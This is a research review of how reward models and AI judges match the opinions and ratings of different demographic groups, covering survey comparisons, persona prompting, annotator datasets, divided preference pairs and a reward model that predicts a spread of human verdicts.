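*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) applies the survey method to seven open reward models: Beaver, LLM-Blender, Starling, UltraRM and three from the OpenAssistant project (one built on DeBERTa, two on Pythia). UltraRM comes from the UltraFeedback project and Starling from work on RLAIF, so both learned at least partly from AI preference labels.

A reward model gives no letter probabilities, so Elle had each model score every answer option as a reply to the question. A softmax function then turned the scores into shares:

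share of option c = e^r(c) / (sum of e^r over all options)

With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three options become shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. Elle compared the shares with how 60 groups answered 493 OpinionQA questions. Elle also made a comparison using PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people of known background rated models' responses.

Overall similarity depended mainly on the model. On PRISM it ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for the larger Pythia model. Part of that range may come from the softmax. If a model's scores were 4, 2 and 0 instead of 2, 1 and 0, the order of the options would be the same but the shares would be 87%, 12% and 2%. A reward model with more widely spaced scores can therefore appear to have stronger preferences than another that ranks every option identically. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward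 Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, warn that each reward model has its own scale, and they avoid comparing score gaps between models.

Elle gives more weight to the ranking of groups, arguing that reward models with the same preference rankings produce the same trained model. That is true if training selects the highest-scoring response, but under KL-regularised training the size of the score gap also affects how often the trained model gives each response.

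### Which groups the reward models matched

On OpinionQA the seven models ranked the 60 groups in similar orders. The average Spearman correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67. Elle also reports a Friedman test, which asks whether some groups rank consistently higher than others. The statistic was 295.7, and it would average 59 if the models ranked the groups independently. The two figures express the same agreement, since for m models and n groups

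average correlation = (Friedman statistic / (n − 1) − 1) / (m − 1)

and (295.7/59 − 1)/6 = 0.67. (Elle's appendix gives almost the same statistic for PRISM, but the arithmetic fits OpinionQA.)

The p-value of under 0.001 overstates the strength of the evidence, because the groups overlap (one respondent counts toward an age group, an income group and a region) and three of the seven models come from one project. On PRISM, the models agreed less, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.66 depending on the trait.

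The best-matched groups were people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked well, while people with more extreme political views ranked poorly. The models' rankings correlated only moderately for region (0.45) and education (0.42), but much more strongly for income (0.91) and political party (0.83).

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) offers a simpler explanation for rankings of this kind. The researchers put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 language models and found that the models favoured options in certain positions or with certain letters, such as "A". Once the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, base models gave every option nearly equal probability. Tuned models varied more from question to question, but they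 still matched the census poorly. GPT-4 came closest to the human data, yet its answers were nearer to the census than to an equal split on only six of the 25 questions.

A model that splits its answers evenly will seem to agree with whichever group is most evenly divided. Suppose a yes-or-no question splits one group 55–45 and another 80–20. A model at 50–50 has a similarity of 0.95 with the first group and 0.70 with the second. It would also score 0.95 with a group that split 45–55, whose majority disagrees with the first group's. On the Pew polls behind OpinionQA, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that low-income people and moderates gave the most evenly spread answers within their categories, while people over 65 and widowed people gave the least even.

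This could explain why Elle's reward models aligned better with low-income people than with people at the political extremes, and why such different models agreed. Elle did not compare the groups with an even split, so the explanation is untested for reward models. It also doesn't settle why OpenAI's tuned models shifted toward liberal and wealthy groups. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift could come from a preference for certain letters or positions, but Santurkar and colleagues had repeated their analysis with the options in different orders and report that their results held.

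### Steering a reward model with a prompt

Elle tried to move the reward models toward the opinions of particular groups by adding a short self-description, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a previous survey answer that revealed membership. The effects were statistically significant but small (effect sizes of 0.086, 0.148 and 0.064), and most models matched the target groups better without the added text. On StereoSet, a test that offers stereotyped and anti-stereotyped continuations of a sentence, the added text made Beaver and LLM-Blender more likely to reward the stereotype.

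Language models respond somewhat better to such prompts than reward models do. In OpinionQA, the same three kinds of prompt brought most models' answers closer to the target group's, but usually by about the same amount for every group, so the differences between groups remained. Liu and colleagues cite a later study in which naming a country's culture in the prompt improved the match for 71–81% of countries in newer models such as GPT-4o. Reward models may respond less because they are trained to score replies, with little training in taking on a role, though no experiment here isolates the cause.

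### Newer reward models and inherited values

Elle ran the experiments between March and November 2024, mostly on models from 2023. Researchers testing newer reward models have studied stereotypes and values more than survey groups. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 models and studied five strong ones in depth. Leading models preferred anti-stereotyped continuations for race and religion but stereotyped ones for gender and profession. These opposite tendencies cancelled out in a single bias score. Across 24 models, scores on RewardBench, the standard test of reward models, correlated positively with avoiding racial stereotypes (0.56) but negatively with avoiding gender stereotypes (−0.37).

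Some of a reward model's values come from the language model it is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten leading reward models, built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, to score every word or word fragment in their vocabulary as a reply to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while Gemma-based models gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love". Psychologists group these words under agency and communion, respectively. The difference was medium-sized and, as expected, reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever.

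An earlier test compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest. Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the original Gemma and Llama models, before any preference training.

They then trained their own reward models from both starting points, with identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through a run on 77,000 comparisons. Largely removing the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. UltraFeedback is well over that size, but a large dataset is not always enough. Models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two families after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's Llama and Gemma models still differed after more than 630,000,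 possibly because that team's training method was designed to preserve abilities of the original model.

Although one-word replies are a narrow test and the training experiments followed only two kinds of value, the results show that two developers could buy identical labels, begin with different starting models, and end up with reward models that favor different values. If a reward model's survey answers differ from a group's, the labels may therefore not be the cause. The starting model can also affect how a reward model handles languages. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found that a Qwen-based model scored most consistently across languages when prompted in Chinese, while models based on Llama and Gemma leaned toward English. The researchers suspect that the mix of languages in the original training text explains this.

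### Whether forced answers are stable

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, argue that multiple-choice surveys measure a model's opinions poorly. They used the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with 62 propositions and no neutral option. Of 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models, ten had used prompts meant to make the model pick an option. Without such a prompt, four of the ten models Röttger and colleagues tested never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant model gave one 76% of the time. In a sample of the invalid answers, models stressed that they could not express an opinion in 95% of cases and set out arguments for both sides in 63%.

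Small changes of wording also changed the results. The researchers tried ten versions of the opening question on the two most compliant models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state your opinion" instead of asking how it "perceives" a proposition moved it from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4) on the test's economic and social axes, farther than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart. Depending on the wording, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral 7B to 14.

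Answers changed again when the prompt asked for free writing, such as a blog post or speech. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model moved from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. Röttger and colleagues recommend using tests that resemble real use, trying many variations of wording, and limiting claims to the setting tested.

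Defenders of surveys point out that a model's overall political direction is steadier than its individual answers. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test as a consistent basis for large comparisons, and cites work by David Rozado that found the same political direction across several questionnaires. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) adds that multiple-choice surveys supply large, reliable datasets and directly comparable distributions, which free text does not. These replies support broad claims about a model's lean in questionnaires, but they do not show that the lean carries over to free text, where Röttger and colleagues found that most of the answers that changed on economic questions moved from left to right. Their review of studies that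 force a choice includes Rozado's.

Reward scores avoid some of these problems. A reward model cannot refuse or answer off-topic, because it scores whatever text it receives, and it gives the same text the same score each time. Elle varied the format of one survey question and found no significant change in how the models ranked the options. That is only one question, however, and Ghazaryan and Dönmez found large format effects in other tests. When choosing which of two situations is more pleasant, one leading reward model was correct 42% of the time with a generic question and 69% when the prompt asked for a pleasant situation. On matched pairs of acceptable and unacceptable actions, clearer instructions raised its accuracy from 39% to almost 100%. A poor match with a group's survey answers could likewise reflect how the researcher posed the question.

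### From a survey answer to a preference label

The objection to forcing a choice is weaker for AI judges than for chatbots. A chatbot can decline to take sides on gun control, but an AI judge has to prefer one response or report a tie, so a forced answer resembles what it normally does. Sensitivity to wording matters more, because developers write the judge's instructions in many ways, and each version could produce different labels.

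The larger difficulty is that survey options are bare opinions, while candidate responses differ in many ways at once. Suppose a user asks whether the country needs stricter gun laws. If one response argues for them and the other against, an AI judge with a liberal lean in surveys may well choose the first. If both responses explain the main arguments but one is clearer, the judge can choose that one without its lean having any effect. A survey cannot measure how often developers' data contain pairs that argue opposite sides, or how much weight the judge gives to an opinion compared with accuracy, clarity or length.

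Elle's reward models also matched less educated people best, while OpenAI's tuned language models matched educated people best. Results from studies that compare AI labels with those of annotators of known background conflict with both surveys, and with each other, on which groups the AI matches best. A developer who wants to know whose preferences a particular judge's labels match therefore has to test that judge on pairs of responses like the ones it will label.

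## AI labels compared with annotators of known demographic background

Some datasets record the gender, age, race and education of each annotator. Researchers can have an AI judge rate the same texts and measure how closely its ratings match each demographic group's. This task is closer to an AI judge's normal work than a survey is, because the model assesses writing instead of stating an opinion. However, in most of these datasets, people rated one comment or email at a time instead of comparing two.

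### Ratings as distributions

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 open models from five families (Gemma, Llama, Ministral, OLMo and Qwen), of which 11 were base models and 12 were tuned to follow instructions. The human ratings came from a collection used in *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025). Removing very small groups left 43,402 ratings from 971 people on 7,210 texts, or about six ratings per text. The raters judged how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite work emails were and how intimate tweets were, each on a five-point scale.

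The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to the five answers and compared it with the answers of each group, using the earth mover's similarity from OpinionQA. Their example is an angry Reddit comment about politicians who restrict what women can do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated how offensive it was:

| | 1 (not at all) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (very) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
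| Men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Llama 70B, no persona | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% |
| Llama 70B as a man | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% |
| Llama 70B as a woman | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

If the five answers are scored 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the men and the women both average 0.375, so comparing averages would put the model equally far from both groups. When full distributions are compared, the model's default answer has a similarity of 0.76 with the men and 0.64 with the women, who were split between the two ends of the scale. The male persona raises the similarity with men to 0.91. The female persona raises the similarity with women only to 0.67, because the model put 84% on "not offensive at all", an answer that only half of the women gave. However, each group had four raters, so one different answer would change a quarter of its distribution.

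### Which raters the models match by default

Without a persona, all the base models and most of the tuned ones matched White raters more closely than Black or Asian raters. The difference in how closely they matched White and Black raters averaged 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for tuned models, or about 0.36 and 0.19 of a step on the five-point scale. Across the three tasks combined, every model matched raters with a college degree most closely. The difference in match between men and women averaged less than 0.01. Base models generally came closest to the oldest raters, while most tuned models came closest to the youngest.

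The results for tuned models varied by task. On offensiveness, their average White–Black gap fell to 0.023, and only nine of the 12 models matched White raters better than Black raters. Nine models also came closest to people with a high school education or less. On politeness, all 12 came closest to college graduates, and half matched Asian raters better than White raters.

Part of the racial gap comes from the number of raters in each group. For many texts, only one Black or one Asian person gave a rating. Suppose half of a group would rate a text 2 and half would rate it 4, and a model predicts exactly that split. Its similarity is 1 when compared with a large sample of the group, but only 0.75 when compared with a single rater, who must answer either 2 or 4. For a model that puts all its probability on one answer, the average similarity is the same with one rater as with many. This helps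 explain why the gap is wider for base models, which spread their predictions over several answers, than for tuned models, which concentrate on one or two.

Occhipinti and colleagues checked for this by keeping one random rating per group for each text and repeating the comparison 20 times. The base models' gaps shrank sharply and a few reversed. The tuned models' gaps also shrank, but White raters stayed ahead in every model and college graduates in all but two. A second check counted only whether the model's most likely answer was also the group's most common one, and White raters were again ahead in every tuned model. The ranking of White above Black raters is therefore more reliable than the figures of 0.089 and 0.047.

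### What a persona changes

A developer might try to correct this lean with persona prompting. Occhipinti and colleagues tested personas that named one or two traits, such as race alone or race and gender. On average, the personas brought 10 of the 11 base models closer to the named groups. Of the 12 tuned models, five moved closer, two didn't change and five moved further away.

The average effect of personas on tuned models was close to zero because gains for some groups offset losses for others. Similarity rose for White raters, men and people with a high school education or a college degree. It fell for Asian raters, women, people with graduate degrees and, most of all, Black raters (by 0.033). The drop was larger on offensiveness, at 0.074 for Black raters and 0.087 for Black women. No minority group lost similarity on politeness. The researchers conclude that personas move a judge toward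 majority groups and away from minority groups, which they define to include women. The education results fit that description less well.

An accurate persona would change the rating by as much as the group differs from raters in general. On offensiveness, tuned models did not do this (ratings run from 0 to 1):

| Group | Group's average compared with all raters | Change when the model takes the persona |
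|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

With a Black persona, the model overshot the real difference by about half. With a female persona, it rated comments as more offensive, although women rated them much as everyone else did. Occhipinti and colleagues interpret this as the model applying a stereotype that certain groups take offence more easily. Across models and personas, the more a persona raised the offensiveness rating, the more the model's similarity to the human annotators fell (a correlation of −0.93).

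On politeness, the same upward shift brought the models' ratings closer to people's, because the models started too low, with an average of 0.38 compared with 0.58 for people. Only five of the 11 personas moved the rating in the direction that the group actually differed. Improved similarity therefore doesn't show that a model has learned anything about a group.

The results also depend on how the prompt describes the persona. When the model instead stated the persona's background in a short interview before rating the text, tuned models did worse for all 16 groups, including White raters and men. The loss for Black raters appeared with both wordings, but the gain for majority groups appeared with only one.

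Other studies also find personas unreliable. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on POPQUORN, the US dataset that supplied the offensiveness and politeness ratings above. Naming a rater's ethnicity in the prompt helped GPT-3.5 predict how offensive Asian and Black raters found a comment, but it made both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worse at predicting Black raters' politeness ratings.

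*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) included placebo personas with irrelevant details such as a zodiac sign or house number. These sometimes changed the ratings of GPT-4o and Claude as much as demographic details did, although without a consistent pattern. A change in a model's labels after a demographic prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model used the information sensibly.

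Giving the model more detail about the rater does not solve the problem. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tested every combination of the available rater traits with five open models. On toxicity, four models improved when given one to three traits. Mistral, the best of them, went from a kappa of 0.276 to 0.323 when told the rater's politics and whether the rater was LGBTQ. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no persona. A full profile of all eight traits was never the best choice on toxicity. This comparison favored short profiles because it set the best of up to 56 three-trait combinations against a single full profile. But for most models, the full profile also did significantly worse than no persona.

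### Estimating a group's average

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, got better results by asking models to estimate what percentage of women, men or nonbinary people would find a comment toxic, instead of asking them to answer as a member of the group. The human standard was unusually good, because at least 50 people from the relevant group gave their own ratings of each of 120 comments. Three GPT models each made smaller errors than a single human estimator. For women, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings.

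A model can match the average of a few raters and still be far from their group's true average. Suppose 30% of women find a comment toxic. One woman's yes-or-no answer, used as an estimate of that share, has an expected squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Averaging four women's answers reduces the error to 0.21/4, or about 0.053. A model that is wrong by 23 percentage points does equally well, because 0.23² is also about 0.053. Such a match is therefore evidence that small rater groups are unreliable, as well as evidence for the model. Where a dataset has only one or two raters from a minority group, a model's estimate could be closer to that group's true average than the dataset's own label is.

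But in a second dataset, the models' errors grew as the group became narrower, for instance when a description combined several traits, and were generally larger for less common racial groups. People were also significantly better than most of the models at estimating how men's and nonbinary people's views of a comment differed. Turning on a model's reasoning mode often made its estimates worse, because the model began to apply a definition of toxicity instead of predicting what people would say. Even an accurate average leaves out the spread of ratings, so a model could correctly give 0.375 for both the men and the women in the Reddit example and still miss the difference in spread between them.

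### Five datasets instead of one

Four of the studies above relied wholly or partly on POPQUORN, so their results could reflect that dataset's peculiarities. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with 219,359 human labels from five datasets of offensive language and hate speech. Both models' labels correlated with the average human label at between 0.47 and 0.85. In three datasets, the models matched that average better than individual annotators matched the average of their peers, and in the other two they did almost as well.

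The researchers then averaged the labels of each group separately. For GPT-4o mini, the correlations were:

| Dataset | White | Black | Asian | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 0.80 | 0.72 | – | – |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| NLPositionality | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| POPQUORN | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.48 | – |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.61 |

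Only the gap between White and Black annotators held across all five datasets, ranging from 0.05 to 0.25. The White–Asian gap was close to zero in NLPositionality, and Hispanic annotators scored higher than White annotators in one dataset but lower in two. White annotators supplied most of the labels in every dataset, and an average over more people is less noisy, so some of the White–Black gap may again come from the difference in the number of raters.

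A second analysis avoids that problem by comparing the model with one annotator at a time. Alipour and colleagues used logistic regression to predict whether the two gave exactly the same label, which happened about 60% of the time. A regression on gender, race and dataset fitted the data very poorly, with a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit on which higher is better) of 0.015. Adding the following factors raised it to 0.213:

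- difficulty, meaning how widely people's labels for the text varied
- sensitivity, meaning how offensive this annotator found the text compared with others who labelled it
- agreement between the annotator and others of the same race or gender
- the annotator's own label, to allow for any general tendency of the model to call texts offensive

Difficulty and the annotator's own label had the largest effects on whether the annotator matched the model. After controlling for these factors, Black annotators still had about 11% lower odds of matching the model than White annotators. If White annotators matched it 60% of the time, Black annotators would match it about 57% of the time.

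The researchers treat difficulty as a confounder because a model can appear biased for or against a group if one group happens to label more of the contested texts. But difficulty also measures disagreement, and no single label can match everyone when people disagree. Some of the improvement from 0.015 to 0.213 therefore reflects the flattening of disagreement into one label, which affects all groups.

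### Conversational safety

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built the DICES dataset to record how different people judge the safety of a chatbot's replies. DICES resembles the material that AI preference labels cover more closely than the other datasets do. Its smaller part has 350 conversations with Google's LaMDA chatbot on sensitive topics, and 123 US raters each judged all of them.

Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation Alignment*, compared GPT-4 with 112 of these raters, leaving out 11 who almost always disagreed with the majority. They counted a reply as unsafe for a rater if it failed any of five tests: harm, unfair bias, misinformation, expressing a political stance and increasing polarisation. GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.61 with the share of raters who called a reply unsafe, and at 0.59 when reduced to safe or unsafe, as the raters' were. The median rater's correlation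 was 0.51, and GPT-4's was higher than that of about four-fifths of the raters.

Among the remaining disagreements, most raters called 27 conversations unsafe that GPT-4 considered safe. In 17 of these, the chatbot had given harmless-looking advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal matter. Most raters accepted 21 conversations that GPT-4 flagged, usually because the chatbot had repeated a stereotype or failed to object to a hateful remark. On these topics GPT-4 differed from the raters as a whole, which a comparison between groups alone could miss.

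Movva and colleagues tested for group differences by correlating GPT-4's scores with the average rating of each of ten groups defined by race and gender. They then shuffled the demographic labels 5,000 times to see what correlations groups of the same size would produce by chance. All ten real correlations fell inside the chance range. For Latina women, that range was 0.44 to 0.64, wide enough that the test could have missed a sizeable gap. The test neither confirms nor rules out White–Black gaps like those in the Alipour study.

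GPT-4 also failed to predict which of two racial groups would find a conversation more unsafe. Its predictions had almost no correlation with the differences between White raters and Black, Asian or Latino raters. This is compatible with the accurate estimates in the study by Amin and colleagues. If 40% of one group and 50% of another call a reply unsafe, a model that estimates 45% for both is only five points off for each group but doesn't show which group objects more.

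### Why studies name different groups

The published conclusions appear to conflict. Sun and colleagues found that models matched White raters best and, on politeness, matched women slightly better than men. Schäfer and colleagues, using the same dataset, found a gap between White and Black raters but no gender effect. Movva and colleagues found no clear group differences. Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) collected ratings from volunteers in 87 countries for *NLPositionality*. GPT-4's judgments of what behaviour is socially acceptable came closest to those of volunteers from English-speaking countries, White volunteers and college-educated volunteers. On hate speech, however, Alipour and colleagues cite the study as showing a better match with Asian Americans.

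In some of these conflicts, both results point the same way but only one is statistically significant. On politeness, Schäfer and colleagues also found the models slightly closer to women than to men, by 0.05 points on the five-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence that GPT-4 is closest to Asian volunteers on hate speech is even weaker. GPT-4's correlations were 0.39 with Asian volunteers, 0.38 with White volunteers and 0.37 with Black volunteers, and none of these correlations was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

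Such results are unstable when groups are small. In the same hate speech data, White volunteers gave 1,831 ratings of 300 texts, while Black volunteers gave 287, fewer than one per text. Schäfer and colleagues found that the models' politeness ratings differed most from those of people who had not finished high school, by up to 0.57 points, but only 76 of the 11,151 ratings came from that group.

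Results also depend on which texts and raters a dataset includes. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) reports that most DICES items are not polarising, in contrast to two toxicity datasets, one of which is among Alipour's five. If groups mostly agree, a judge can't be much closer to one than to another. Datasets with only US raters also can't show differences between countries. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) found that four small models consistently diverged from raters in sub-Saharan Africa, a group that POPQUORN and DICES do not cover.

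Different measures can favour different groups even on the same data. Suppose a judge rates four texts 2, 3, 4 and 5, while group A rates them 1, 2, 3 and 4, and group B rates them 2, 3, 5 and 4. The judge is closer to group A by correlation (1.0 against 0.8) but closer to group B by average error (0.5 points against 1). Similarly, in the Alipour study, correlations were higher for women than for men in four of the five datasets, but in the regression the models were slightly less likely to match a woman's label exactly than a man's.

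Correlation is often the more relevant of the two measures for preference labels, because a judge that rates every text one step too offensive will still pick the less offensive of two responses. Much of the harm that Occhipinti and colleagues found from personas was a general upward shift in offensiveness ratings, which might partly cancel out when a judge compares two responses under the same persona. None of these studies tested this on pairs of responses.

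Differences in task and measure also help explain the conflict with opinion surveys. In surveys, OpenAI's tuned models came closest to educated people, while Elle's reward models came closest to less educated people. Occhipinti's tuned judges came closest to one group or the other depending on whether they rated politeness or offensiveness. Chance affects surveys less because many people answer each question, but a model that spreads its answers evenly can seem close to whichever group is most divided. Rating data is distorted mainly by having too few people per group. Legal judgment may follow a different pattern. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), which compared people's and models' views of what is legally reasonable, found modest but consistent differences between groups over a whole set of questions, but few strong ones on any single question.

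The studies support the conclusion that AI labels for offensive language and politeness in the US are closer to White raters' labels than to Black raters'. This difference appears across several datasets and measures, though it is often small and its size is uncertain. Findings about gender, age, education and other racial groups depend much more on the task and the data.

### Individuals within a group

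A group's average ratings can match an AI judge well even when many of its members' ratings don't. Movva and colleagues calculated each rater's correlation with GPT-4 in the DICES data. The standard deviation of these correlations was 0.107 across all 112 raters, and within the ten race and gender groups it ranged from 0.075 for Latina women to 0.132 for Asian men. Race and gender were therefore weak predictors of how closely a rater would agree with GPT-4.

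The size of the group differences also suggests that an AI judge could match each group's average exactly and still predict individual ratings poorly. On offensiveness, Black raters in the Occhipinti study averaged 0.07 higher than White raters on the 0-to-1 scale, or 0.28 of a step. If ratings in both groups followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one step, a randomly chosen Black rater would find a comment more offensive than a randomly chosen White rater about 58% of the time.

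Personas make this worse when they give every member of a group similar answers. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (Sarumi, Welch and colleagues, 2025) tests Llama 2 in the role of the annotators of two abuse datasets, one of tweets about Brexit and one of conversations with chatbots. On the tweets, the six human annotators agreed at 0.35 on Krippendorff's alpha, while the six personas agreed at between 0.58 and 0.81, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed. The persona of a Muslim migrant man came closest to two annotators from the Western comparison group. On the chatbot conversations, only two of the eight personas resembled any of the human annotators, and both were White British women.

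Llama 2 is an old model, and these datasets have only six and eight annotators. But Occhipinti and colleagues cite work by Orlikowski and others showing that information about individual raters (their past ratings or stated values) also predicts new ratings better than demographic labels do.

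## Comparisons judged by several people: how AI judges treat disagreement

Ratings of offensiveness and politeness mostly cover one text at a time. Studying how an AI judge handles disagreement over a comparison requires several people's verdicts on the same pair of responses, but many preference datasets publish only one combined label. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) released the individual verdicts behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and tested how reward models and an AI judge treat the pairs people disagreed on.

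### How often people prefer opposite responses

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four annotators, from a pool of 189, compared each pair and marked their preference as slight or significant, or called it a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five workers, from a pool of roughly 1,000 in the US, scored both responses in each pair from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference between the two scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

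A pair counted as diverging if the annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. Preferences diverged in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement.

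These rates depend on how many people judge each pair. If 80% of people prefer response A, three random annotators will disagree 48% of the time and four will disagree 59% of the time. The rates also depend on who the annotators are. MultiPref used both crowd workers and screened experts, and *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that three open AI judges agreed with the crowd workers more than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

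### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to list the causes. Three of them then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
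| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or garbled content | 14% | 24% |

In one prompt, a user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as robust and scalable, while the other showed a database command line. In another, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one response took 356 words and the other 53. In a third, a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response rejected the idea and the other listed methods.

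Most of the disagreements involved something other than error, mainly differences in taste or underspecified prompts. The researchers inferred the causes by reading the pairs, and they agreed moderately with one another (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). Many pairs that people agree on also differ in length, so a difference in length does not prove that length caused the disagreement.

### What an AI judge does with a divided pair

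Zhang and colleagues gave the same kinds of pairs to an AI judge, using the prompt from Arena-Hard, a popular chatbot benchmark. The judge could name a winner or call a tie. It named a winner at these rates:

| Human verdicts | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverged strongly | 76.0% | 65.0% |

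The judge called ties much more often when people did, so it could decline to pick a winner. But on MultiPref it picked a winner just as often when people disagreed as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2 it picked a winner seven percentage points less often across all the pairs people disagreed on, but no less often for the pairs they disagreed on most strongly.

Picking a winner when annotators disagree is reasonable if the developer only wants the majority's choice. It does more damage when the judge consistently takes the same side of a recurring dispute. On diverging MultiPref pairs where one response complied with a potentially harmful request and the other refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. When both responses refused, those that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time and lost 12%, while those with a flat statement that the model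 could not comply won 22% and lost 71%. Some of this lean could reflect the majority view, since annotators can split three to one on a diverging pair.

The researchers also looked at ambiguous prompts, where a model can either cover several readings or ask what the user meant. Scoring one response at a time, the judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several readings and 6.94 to those that asked for clarification. This comparison used only the judge's scores, so it doesn't show whether people would disagree with the judge.

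### A reward model that predicts a spread

In theory, a reward model trained on every annotator's label should give two responses closer scores when people disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues found this only to a limited extent. For a model trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores, the average score gap was 1.57 when people agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they diverged and 0.86 when they mostly called a tie. The gap was 1.34 for pairs on which people strongly diverged.

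A small gap can mean either that nobody has a preference or that people have strong and opposite ones. A single score per response cannot distinguish these cases, so the researchers trained a model to predict a mean and a variance for each response. It works as follows:

1. The model reads the prompt and a response, and predicts a mean reward μ and a standard deviation σ. Together they describe a bell curve of how much different people would value the response.
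2. For responses A and B, the difference between the two rewards is also a bell curve, with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B. During training, the correlation ρ is higher when more annotators called the pair a tie, because people tend to value similar responses alike.
3. Fixed cut-offs divide this curve into verdicts. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and anything higher is a significant preference for A. Negative values work the same way for B.
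4. The area under each part of the curve is the predicted share of annotators who give that verdict. Training adjusts the means and variances to bring these shares closer to the real ones.

Suppose both responses have the same mean and ρ is 0. If each σ is 0.2, the model predicts that 92% of annotators will call a tie. If each σ is 1, it predicts that 28% will call a tie and 36% will prefer each response, including 14% with a significant preference. An ordinary reward model would give a score gap of zero in both cases.

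To find diverging pairs, the researchers calculated |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B), where λ is a weight tuned on separate data. The value is low when the means are close compared with the spread. They measured success by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen diverging pair ranks as more divisive than one chosen randomly from the rest. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

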